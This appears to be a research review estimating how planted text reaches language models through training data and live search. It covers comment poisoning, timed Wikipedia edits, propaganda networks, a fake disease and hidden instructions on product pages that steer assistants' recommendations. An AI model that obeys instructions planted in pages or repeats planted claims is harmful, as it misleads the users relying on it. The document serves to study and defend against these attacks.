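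To estimate the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many training corpora. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. In a larger sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and those pages passed the later stages as often as the others, P(include) would fall to 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further, but the researchers could not measure by how much because, for ethical reasons, they posted nothing on real websites.

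They tested the second stage on stored copies of pages, replacing existing comments with planted questions and answers. They then ran the program that extracts text for Dolma 3, which discards menus and other clutter but kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Comments usually get through because they are ordinary text in the same file as the article.

The third stage used Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages survived all three. The filters score whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the page around it. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%. Survival did not improve significantly when a language model revised the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

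The 5.5% is an average over pages in all languages, and the language filter removes most non-English pages. The rate for English pages alone might be closer to 14%, if the other two filters remove the same share of English pages as of other pages. Other developers use different filters, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low for their corpora.

Programmatic advertisements, which networks sell through automatic auctions, also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they fail at the second stage. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. The auction runs only when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running its scripts.

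Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most ad slots then filled, but 76% held a frame from another website, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but only Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. P(captured) is therefore practically zero, and buying more advertisements would not help an attacker. The result does not cover sponsored articles, which publishers build into their own pages.

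### From documents to attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then N attempts put about N × p documents in the corpus, and an attacker who wants n documents needs about n/p attempts. For 250 documents at the rate above, that is about 190,000 attempts. Because this is an average, roughly half of campaigns that size would fall short. About 210,000 attempts would give a 97% chance of reaching 250 if each page survived independently, but pages on the same site share a layout and moderators, so their survival is correlated.

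An attempt here means a page drawn at random, and most such pages have no comment section. The number of comments actually posted is much smaller:

250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

This is the more useful figure for judging how visible a campaign would be.

The comments are also short, at about 50 tokens each, while Souly and colleagues' backdoor documents averaged about 1,700. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, matching their 250 documents would take about 8,400 comments in the corpus, which would require over 6 million attempts.

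The choice between the fixed-count and topic-share hypotheses makes an even larger difference. The last three rows below give an invented example in which the finished corpus contains a million true documents on the topic and every document counts equally. To reach a topic share of s, the attacker needs 1,000,000 × s / (1 − s) planted documents.

| Target | Planted documents in the corpus | Pages tried at random | Comments posted |
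|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count of 250 | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 1% of the topic | 10,100 | 7.5 million | 260,000 |
| 10% of the topic | 111,000 | 83 million | 2.8 million |
| 50% of the topic | 1 million | 740 million | 25 million |

Graf and colleagues' conclusion that commenting software could post enough comments depends on the figures in the first row. A campaign of 25 million comments would be far harder to hide.

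If only 20 true documents mention a company, an attacker needs to get 20 planted documents into the corpus to make up half the topic. That takes about 15,000 random pages or 500 comments, though 20 planted documents may be too few for a model to learn the claim.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

A false statement on Wikipedia would carry more weight than one in a blog comment, but editors usually remove vandalism within minutes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, not the live site. The snapshots then followed a published schedule and copied articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before an article was copied could therefore stay in the training data permanently, even if an editor reverted it an hour later.

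Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. They made no edits themselves. They based the figure on an estimate of how accurately an outsider could predict when the snapshot would reach each article, and on how quickly editors had reverted changes over an 18-month period. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were higher than for English because smaller encyclopedias have more predictable snapshots. They expected bans and limits on the rate of editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

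Each attempt to plant text in Wikipedia has a 6.5% chance of reaching the snapshot, before any later filtering, which is about 50 times the figure for comments. But Wikipedia has only a few articles on any one subject, so an attacker who needed 250 documents would have to alter 250 different articles, most of them about other subjects. On a topic with few other sources, one altered article could be a substantial share of the text.

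The same paper describes an attack on image collections that their publishers distribute as lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, and for $60 a year anyone could buy enough of them to control at least 0.01% of the images in each collection. Six of the collections now include checksums, which reveal whether an image has changed. If a corpus stores the text itself, buying an expired address does not change what the corpus already contains, but the new owner can still publish pages for future crawls to collect.

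Wikipedia's snapshot process has changed since 2023, so the 6.5% should not be applied to current data. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, now provides the snapshots monthly instead of twice a month and directs users to a newer kind of export. According to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, the new files come from a stored table of page content. The stated aim is to make the service more dependable.

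Carlini and colleagues had recommended taking articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot to allow time for trusted editors' corrections. They calculated that extending this time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reverted from 50% to 90%. It is unclear whether the new exports include either safeguard.

Some developers no longer depend on the public snapshots. Wikimedia Enterprise, the organisation's commercial service, offers a live stream of every change and bulk copies on a schedule the customer controls. An attacker would find it harder to predict when a customer takes its copy. A developer using the live stream would still need to discard edits that editors later reverted.

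### How curation changes both sides

Filters remove true text as well as planted text. The ratio between the two in the finished corpus is

planted / true in the corpus = (planted / true on the web) × (planted survival rate / true survival rate)

If a filter removes 95% of both the planted and the true text on a topic, the number of planted documents falls twentyfold, but their share of the topic stays the same. Any strict filter therefore protects the model if poisoning depends on a fixed number of documents. If poisoning depends on the share of the topic, a filter protects the model only if it removes a larger proportion of the planted text than of the true text.

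Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a document, can favour the attacker. News agencies' reports and encyclopedia entries appear word for word on many sites, so deduplication may remove much of the true text on a subject. In Graf and colleagues' test, deduplicating whole documents removed none of the planted comments, because each was on a different page. A filter that compared paragraphs could catch a comment repeated word for word, but probably not the same claim reworded.

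Graf and colleagues explain that developers typically train quality filters to recognise pages that resemble Wikipedia or seem educational. The filters do not check facts. One of the researchers' test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it scored nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic. Quality filters tend to remove badly written pages, so they may remove more planted text than true text if the planted text is mainly on low-quality websites. Dolma 3 sets a separate threshold for each topic, so a single survival rate won't fit claims about both medicine and travel.

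Developers may also up-weight documents from sources they trust, so the model trains on them more often. This usually increases the share of true text in training, because carefully edited sources are more often right. But if a false edit reached a Wikipedia snapshot, the same weighting would make the model train on that edit more often too.

The example below combines these steps, using invented figures. Four-fifths of the true pages are copies, and the quality filter keeps 20% of the true text and 10% of the planted text. The model trains five times on 50 of the surviving true documents.

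| Stage | True documents | Planted documents | Topic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the web | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| After deduplication | 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| After the quality filter | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| After up-weighting | 600 | 100 | 14% |

Curation removed 90% of the planted documents, but their share of the topic rose from 9% to 14% because it removed an even larger fraction of the true pages. If fewer of the true pages had been copies, the planted share would have fallen. Graf and colleagues measured survival only for pages with comments, so their results can't be used to predict whether the share would rise or fall for a real claim. Predicting that would require running a sample of true pages on the same topic through the same filters.

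### Rewriting and text from other models

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this. For each type of attack, they took about 300 poisoned pages that had passed the filters and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of pages. Gibberish survived in only 1.2%, and the trigger for harmful answers in 6.7%. Paraphrasing meant to preserve meaning will tend to keep fluent false claims and drop meaningless strings.

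If the rewritten pages replaced the originals, an attacker would need about 285,000 attempts instead of 190,000 to get 250 claims into the corpus. The topic share would not change if true claims survived rewriting equally often, but the study did not test whether they do. Rewriting might help the attacker, since it puts a casual comment into the formal style that Li and colleagues found models favour. A developer who kept both versions would also give the model a second wording of the same claim.

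Developers also train models on answers that other models have written. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether poison spreads this way. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 5,000 examples, of which 2% were poisoned. The planted claims included that the mathematical constant e is 3.14 (it is about 2.72) and that OpenAI is the best technology company. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions and counted how many answers contained the planted claim.

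With ordinary poisoning, fewer than 0.1% did according to the paper's text, though the rate reaches 1.1% in its detailed results. The rate is low mainly because people rarely ask about the poisoned subject. At most 0.24% of the questions in the datasets the researchers analysed were related to it. Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists existing attacks.

That conclusion is less reassuring for beliefs. If few answers concern the subject, few state the truth about it, so the planted claim could still dominate the next model's training text on that subject. Even a rate of 0.2% would put 2,000 planted statements among a million synthetic answers, well above the 250 that would be enough if poisoning takes a fixed number of documents.

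Liang and colleagues then changed the attack by inserting the planted claim into answers about unrelated subjects, so that the model learned to bring it up in any context. In the most effective version, 62–88% of the synthetic answers contained the claim, depending on the subject. When they trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's answers, ordinary poisoning lost much of its effect after the first generation, while the new attack kept its strength.

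A model that praises OpenAI in most of its answers would be easy to notice, however, and the attacker in this study could edit the fine-tuning data directly. A planted comment below an unrelated article has a similar structure, but planted comments would make up far less than 2% of a web corpus. Neither study tested whether a claim would spread between models at such a low share.

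## Estimating how much true text stands against a claim

Calculating planted documents' share of a topic requires both their number and the amount of text that supports the true claim. Commercial developers don't disclose their corpora, so outsiders can't count that text directly. The best substitute is to count it in an open corpus, such as Dolma or The Pile, and assume that the private corpus covers the topic about as densely.

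### Counting documents on a topic

The count starts with a search for every document that mentions the subject by name, abbreviation or synonym. The medical researchers counted concepts in The Pile this way. Such a count includes many pages that don't address the claim.

Reading a random sample of those pages, and recording whether each one supports the true claim, the planted claim or neither, gives a better estimate. Suppose 40,000 documents name a battery manufacturer, and an attacker wants models to claim that its batteries catch fire. If 10 of 200 sampled documents contain evidence that the batteries are safe, the corpus probably has about 2,000 such documents, although sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from 1,100 to 3,600. If none of the 200 do, the corpus could still have as many as 600. Showing that very few documents contradict the planted claim therefore takes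 a larger sample, or a narrower search for pages that also contain words such as "fire" and "recall".

The balance can differ between languages, so an assessor should repeat the count for each language people are likely to ask in. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents, for articles that the Chinese government had scripted or published in an official study app.

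A companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the method. Software listed every five-word sequence in each document and compared the list with the sequences in known state articles. The similarity score is 0 if two documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match.

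About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, peaking at 24% for keywords about plenums, the meetings of the Communist Party's central committee. The overall figure would therefore understate the state's share of the text on that topic by a factor of almost 15.

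Even 24% is not the topic share of any particular claim. The method detects shared wording, so it would also match an article that quoted a state report to criticise it. The other 76% of documents do not all oppose the state's account either. If a tenth of them are critical of the party, state text makes up 76% of the documents that take a side, but if half are, it makes up 39%. Only reading a sample would show which figure is closer.

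Matching by wording has the advantage of finding copies. State phrasing recirculates through ordinary web pages, according to a summary of the research by Princeton SPIA (2026), the public affairs school of one co-author's university. A search limited to government websites would miss those pages.

For closed models, memorised phrases provide indirect evidence of what was in the training data. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of phrases distinctive of Chinese state media. The models completed 3–10% of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases from general web text. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher rates for both kinds of phrase. These completions are good evidence that the training data included state text, but they can't show how much, because models easily memorise slogans that officials repeat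 word for word, and larger models memorise more of everything.

### Data voids

A data void is a topic with little reliable text. The idea comes from research on search engines, which return bad results when a query has few good ones. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots that search the web.

The topic-share hypothesis predicts that models are most vulnerable in data voids. Suppose a model needs at least m planted documents to learn a claim that nobody disputes. If the corpus contains n_t true documents of equal weight, and an attacker wants the planted ones to make up a fraction s of the topic, then

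planted documents needed = the larger of m and n_t × s / (1 − s)

If m is 250, a figure borrowed from the backdoor experiments, and the attacker wants to supply half the documents on the topic, then 10,000 true documents require 10,000 planted ones, while 250 planted ones are enough against 250 true documents or fewer. A few dozen accurate pages therefore don't increase the number of documents the attacker must plant, although they do weaken the attack's result.

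Live search needs a separate count, because a chatbot reads only the few pages its search returns. If seven of ten results are planted, planted pages make up 70% of what the chatbot reads, even if thousands of accurate pages rank lower. An assessor can enter likely questions into a search engine and classify the top results. A topic may have little accurate text in the training data but plenty in search results, like a news story that broke after the training data ended. The reverse can happen when a question about a well-covered subject is worded so unusually that it matches only planted pages.

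From outside, it is often hard to tell whether an answer came from training or from search. The claim must come from training if the model still makes it with search switched off, and from search if the planted pages appeared after the training data ended. A link to a planted page shows that the search returned it, but the model might have given the same answer without it. Some cases remain unresolved because many chatbots search without the user asking, and not all let the user prevent it.

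### The Pravda network

Pravda, which is unconnected with the newspaper of that name, is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts its output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, calls the apparent aim "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The term means publishing propaganda so that language models will absorb and repeat it.

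In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported how ten leading chatbots responded to the network's false claims. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

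The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested fewer chatbots and wrote most of their own questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. Their last criticism is that NewsGuard mixes up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as false. But The Decoder's breakdown lists debunked answers separately, so this criticism may concern borderline cases.

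Their case for data voids comes from the kinds of question that produced Pravda links. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Questions | Answers | Answers with Pravda links |
|---|---|---|
| 3 about broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| 5 adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 about details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, links to Pravda should have appeared for every kind of question. They appeared only for narrow ones, such as questions about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, so the researchers conclude that chatbots cited Pravda because they lacked better sources.

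This pattern fits the topic-share hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because a successful campaign would also show up mainly where little true text opposes it. The two explanations are compatible, since planted articles make up a larger share of a topic when there is a void of true text. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially, and Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats both voids and deliberate grooming as contributing factors.

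The study also didn't measure how much reliable text existed on each claim. The narrow questions closely followed the wording of Pravda stories, and a search engine would tend to return those stories for that reason alone. Rewording the questions while keeping the claims the same would help separate the effect of scarce coverage from the effect of matching words.

Data voids explain the links better than the false answers. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, according to the percentages in the paper. At least 17 of the false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. They could have come from training, from other websites repeating the claims, or from the model agreeing with the question. The researchers doubt that the false answers arose mainly because the models made things up, partly because several chatbots supported the same false claims, but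 they didn't rule it out.

We therefore don't know whether Pravda's articles influenced models through training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy treats NewsGuard's audit as evidence about training data. However, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), the audit's own report, describes the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests live search. Links to Pravda sites are clear signs of retrieval. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots to see what users would see, so they could not isolate what the models had learned in training.

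Voids can also fill up, because once journalists publish a false claim in order to debunk it, later searches can find something reliable. In an informal test in November 2025, an author at the University of Technology Sydney asked ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's questions, about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump and about Volodymyr Zelensky banning the social network Truth Social. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checks (UTS, 2025). However, the Truth Social claim was already a poor test of a void in April, when none of the answers about it linked to Pravda, according to the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

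### An invented eye condition

A data void is most complete when the subject doesn't exist. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing the eyes. They posted two fake studies on a preprint server, a site for papers that haven't been peer reviewed. Both have since been taken down, according to Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

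The team made the studies easy to recognise as fake. The studies' supposed author worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, neither of which exists. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* adds that the acknowledged funders included the University of Fellowship of the Ring. The disease's name was another clue, since "mania" is a psychiatric term.

Chatbots still presented the condition as real. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT might have told someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids in 2025 that the cause was bixonimania. These accounts don't report how often chatbots made the mistake.

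The early answers probably came from live search rather than training. Two papers are far fewer than the backdoor experiments needed, but a search engine can return a single paper. The source of the later answers is harder to determine from outside. Oddity Central's *Bixonimania* reports that real researchers began citing the fake studies in peer-reviewed papers, so the training data for a model trained in 2025 could have included several mentions of the condition, in sources that developers tend to trust.

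The amount of competing text also depends on how users asked. Some named bixonimania, and the planted papers were almost the only text available about it. Under the topic-share hypothesis, a chatbot should then repeat the claim. Others only described their symptoms. Medical websites have many pages on sore eyes and pink eyelids, including pages about conjunctivitis, allergies and eye strain, so the planted papers had to compete with them. An answer of "bixonimania" to those questions is therefore much harder to reconcile with a simple topic-share rule, unless the search happened to rank the fake papers near the top. A controlled comparison of the two kinds of question, with search on and off, would have been more informative than the anecdotes.

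Because of later news coverage, most text about bixonimania now probably describes it as a hoax, so asking a current chatbot about the condition is a poor way to learn how the original papers affected earlier chatbots.

### State media and answers in different languages

The bixonimania papers had almost no competing text because nobody else had heard of the condition. Governments can reduce competing text by banning it. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues explain that when a country stops its media from criticising the government, text in that country's language becomes less critical, and so does the training data. Censorship increases the government's share of the topic by removing opposing text, and state media increases it by adding supporting text, even if neither is aimed at AI.

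To test whether such text could change a model, the researchers further pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on state media. They compared its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions with those of the same model without this training. After as few as 6,400 documents, the further-trained model gave the more pro-government answer to nearly 80% of prompts in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, which share tokens with Chinese.

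*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* also describes versions of the model trained on state-controlled but unscripted news and on general web text from CulturaX. The general-text version is the better control, because the 80% figure includes any effect of training on more Chinese text. It is still an imperfect control, because 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state media.

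This experiment shows that state text can influence a model through training, without search. Waight and colleagues looked in commercial models for the pattern such training would leave. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer had come from. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. The researchers found the same tendency with questions from real users and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

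They then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each with one dominant language. In countries with a less free press, models gave more pro-government answers in that language than in English, while the difference was small in countries with the freest press. Messing repeated the comparison with newer models and 38 countries, and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this pro-government tilt.

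The audits cannot show how much of the difference comes from state media. People who write in a language may hold different views for other reasons, and developers may post-train models differently in each language. If a chatbot has search, the results would also contribute, because Chinese questions tend to bring up Chinese pages. Outsiders cannot separate these influences in a closed model. The Llama 2 experiment makes training a plausible cause, but it used a high concentration of one kind of text.

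### Can planted text move well-covered topics?

China's leaders are among the most written-about people in the world, so Waight and colleagues' results are the best available evidence that heavy coverage does not make a topic safe. Fine-tuning experiments also support this, since poisoning well-known facts took only about 1.7 times as many samples as poisoning obscure ones.

The evidence is less damaging to the topic-share hypothesis than it first appears, because the hypothesis implies only that changing a model's beliefs about a well-covered topic takes more text. A government that controls newspapers, websites and official apps can supply that text. CulturaX contains 3.1 million matching documents, about 12,000 times the 250 used in the backdoor work. The Chinese audits do undermine the use of raw coverage as a measure of protection. A million pages on a subject offer little defence if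 most of them repeat the official view, or if the critical ones are in another language.

The Llama 2 experiment used far fewer documents, 6,400, but it added the state text after pretraining, with little or nothing in the new data to oppose it. Llama 2 had also trained overwhelmingly on English, so it had seen relatively little Chinese text about these subjects. Favourability is also easier to shift than a fact, because a model can describe a leader more warmly without contradicting anything it has learned about him. Ranking California ahead of Texas would contradict the atlases.

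Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, was strongly favourable to China in both English and Chinese, ranking first among nine current models in each language. In spot checks, he found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in its English answers. English web text contains much criticism of the Chinese government, so the balance of the open web seems an unlikely explanation. The developer's choice of training data or its post-training could explain the result, and measuring the topic's share of an open corpus would not detect either.

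## Judging attempts to steer product recommendations through seeded web content

People now ask chatbots what to buy, which gives sellers a reason to change what assistants write. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which product and service recommendations made up about 2% of ChatGPT conversations. Sellers who want to appear in those answers can publish product pages, reviews, "best of" lists and forum posts for assistants to pick up.

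Seeded web content can affect a product recommendation through training, retrieval or an assistant's memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user between conversations.

| Route | What the seller needs | Who gets the steered answer | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Enough text in the training data to change what the model learns | Everyone who uses the model | Until the developer retrains or repairs the model |
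| Retrieval | A page among the few the system reads for a question | Anyone whose question brings up that page | As long as the page ranks highly |
| Memory | A user who opens a link or document containing an instruction | That user | Until the user deletes the note |

The brand experiments described earlier concern the training route, which is slow and uncertain for a seller. The memory route affects one user at a time, so strictly speaking it isn't belief manipulation. The retrieval route can work within a day, and most of the evidence on product recommendations is about this route.

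### A contest for a few places

A chatbot that searches the web typically works in stages. A search engine finds candidate pages, and a second program, the reranker, scores them against the question and keeps a small number, k. The language model then writes an answer from those k pages, or from short extracts of them. If s of the k pages are seeded, then

seeded share of the evidence = s / k

Suppose someone asks for the best cordless drill, and the system reads five pages, two of which one manufacturer seeded. Seeded pages then make up 40% of the evidence, no matter how many pages about drills are on the web.

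| Pages about drills on the web | Seeded pages on the web | Seeded share of the web's pages | Seeded pages among the five read | Seeded share of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 2 | 40% |
| 1 million | 2 | 0.0002% | 2 | 40% |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows why publishing in bulk can fail. Two thousand pages that the search engine ranks below fifth place have no effect on this answer.

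A seller can gain by winning more of the five places or by making each seeded page influence the answer more. The competition formula for training text also applies here, with the k pages in place of the corpus. If two of the five pages are seeded and each has twice the influence of an independent page, they have 57% of the total weight. If each has half the influence, they have 25%.

The chance that a model recommends the seeded drill depends on both these percentages and what the other pages favour. A model that picks the best-supported drill will choose a rival if all three independent pages prefer that rival, but it will choose the seeded drill, which has two pages, if the three prefer different rivals. A consistent message had the same advantage in the experiments on contradictory training text.

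Reading more pages would usually dilute a small campaign. Two seeded pages in the top five results make up 40% of the evidence if the model reads five pages and 10% if it reads 20, provided the seller has no others between sixth and twentieth place. In a data void, though, there may be too few independent pages to fill even the top five.

*PoisonedRAG*, an attack that Zou and colleagues first described in 2024, is the standard demonstration that a few documents planted in a collection of millions can corrupt the answers of a system that retrieves them. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) describes the effect as reliable. But the attacker in that work puts documents straight into the collection the system searches. As *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) points out, someone on the open web has to publish a page and then compete for a place in the search results.

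### Early experiments on pages written for models

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting a page so that AI search tools are more likely to use it. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aggarwal and colleagues found that changes such as adding citations and statistics made a page substantially more visible in generated answers.

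Kumar and Lakkaraju's *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, also from 2024, showed that adding a specially computed string of text to a product's page made models more likely to recommend the product. Computing the string required access to the model's parameters, which sellers don't have for commercial chatbots, and the researchers did not test the string on a commercial search tool.

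In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested the commercial tools Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They set up 50 web pages for invented products, some of which contained instructions, hidden from human visitors, to recommend only the product on that page. The systems they tested are now more than two years old.

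When Bing compared two similar invented cameras, it recommended the one with the hidden instruction 2.5 times as often as its rival. Without the instruction, Bing had always recommended both, so the attack worked by making Bing recommend the rival less often. Another test compared invented cameras with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras in 34.0% of answers without an attack and 59.4% with one, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras.

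Those rates assume that the page is already among the k. The researchers' pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so they told the assistant in their questions to look on their own website. In a smaller test, they used the lab's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, because that page already ranked highly in searches for the lab. They added a footnote claiming that GitHub was the only reliable source about their work, and both search tools repeated the claim.

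An explicit instruction worked best, but sometimes the page only had to greet the assistant by name and praise the product. A defence that only looks for instructions would therefore miss some of these pages. An attack phrased like the user's request made the camera the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0–9% for other phrasings.

A page can also promote or suppress products on other sites. In a test with invented news outlets, an instruction on one page made Bing cite only a different, favoured outlet in at most 25% of attempts, whereas direct attacks worked 95–100% of the time. The indirect attack worked best when the page containing the instruction came last in the search results. In 80% of its successes, Bing's answer did not mention that page, so a seller could deny any connection with it.

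### When every seller competes

Nestaas and colleagues then varied how many of four competing listings used hidden instructions. A seller got more recommendations by using them, whatever the others did. But as more sellers used them, every seller ended up with fewer recommendations than if nobody had, which is a form of prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers reached through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it read several conflicting instructions.

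They found a similar pattern when models chose between plugins, outside tools that an assistant can call. Claude 3 Opus normally preferred a news plugin that drew on several providers. One outlet could override this preference by exaggerating in its plugin's description, but once several outlets did the same, the model went back to the neutral plugin or chose none.

The sellers' collective loss came from how the models reacted to rival attacks, so a newer model might behave differently. Ordinary self-promotion without instructions harms shoppers regardless of the model. If five drill makers each win one of the five places in an answer, none gains an advantage over the others, but the answer no longer draws on any independent review.

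### Tests from 2026

*SAGEO Arena* (2026) notes that most generative engine optimization experiments start with the altered page already among those the model reads. They measure how much weight the model gives the page, but not whether a search would retrieve it. An edit could make a page more persuasive to the model but also make it match the search query less well, so that it is no longer retrieved.

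*GEO-Bench* (2026) compares 15 ways of altering a page by how much each raises the page's rank. A method called LLM Guidance scored between 0.08 and 0.15 on the study's scale of rank gain when four language models ranked the pages, but 0.29 when BGE, a conventional reranker, ranked them. The program that ranks pages may therefore be easier to influence than the model that writes the answer.

The same comparison includes a method labelled STS, presumably Kumar and Lakkaraju's "strategic text sequence". Its gains were close to zero, ranging from −0.002 to 0.019. It also made the page's text about nine times less predictable, so a simple filter could catch it. The weak gains suggest that a result from 2024 can be a poor guide to what works now.

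Plainer edits are harder to distinguish from good writing. A language model judged whether each page was suspicious, using a threshold that flagged 6% of unaltered pages.

| Edit | Share of altered pages flagged |
|---|---|
| Adding quotations or statistics | 74–76% |
| General improvement of the content | 31% |
| LLM Guidance | 18% |
| A more authoritative tone | 10% |

*Counter-GEO-Bench* cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that the retrieval stage filtered out 98.2% of traditional black-hat search optimisation (techniques that search engines prohibit, such as stuffing a page with keywords). Tactics aimed at language models still reached the stage where the system writes its summary.

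Li, Shao and colleagues tested seven generative engine optimisation (GEO) methods with five language models. The attacker could rewrite one page but could not change its facts. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 50.3% of cases on average. The researchers then trained a reranker to demote pages that looked optimised and gave the language model written guidance on choosing sources. The success rate fell to 6.2%, and the system still used ordinary pages 94.1% as much as before.

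The defence also worked on GEO methods it was not trained on. But the researchers ran everything in their own search system, so the 50.3% is not an estimate for ChatGPT or Gemini. Sellers who knew how the reranker worked would also look for edits that raise their rankings.

Studies also differ in what they count as success. Sellers care most about being recommended, but a chatbot might cite a manufacturer's page for the weight of a drill and then recommend a competitor's drill. For this reason, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* treats endorsement separately from citation. Counting citations can overstate a campaign's success.

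### Which pages assistants use for product advice

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues audited the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, along with AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. They took 117 product questions that real users had typed into chatbots and submitted each three times, from the Netherlands, without logging in. The queries they published were general, such as which phone has the best camera.

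Overlap in the table is the number of items two answers have in common, as a percentage of all the different items in both.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers stating a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers calling a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap of products when repeating a question | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Overlap of source websites when repeating a question | 26% | 30% | 46% |
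| Editorial and review sites among the sources shown | 57% | 45% | 25% |

Two lists of five products that share one or two would overlap by about 18%. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the method counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, a screenshot of ChatGPT recommending a product is weak evidence of how often it does so.

The same variation makes seeded pages easy to miss. If a page appears in 20% of answers to a question, there is a 51% chance that it appears in none of three answers and an 11% chance that it appears in none of ten. Anyone checking whether a campaign worked should repeat each question many times, and should have asked the same questions before the campaign began.

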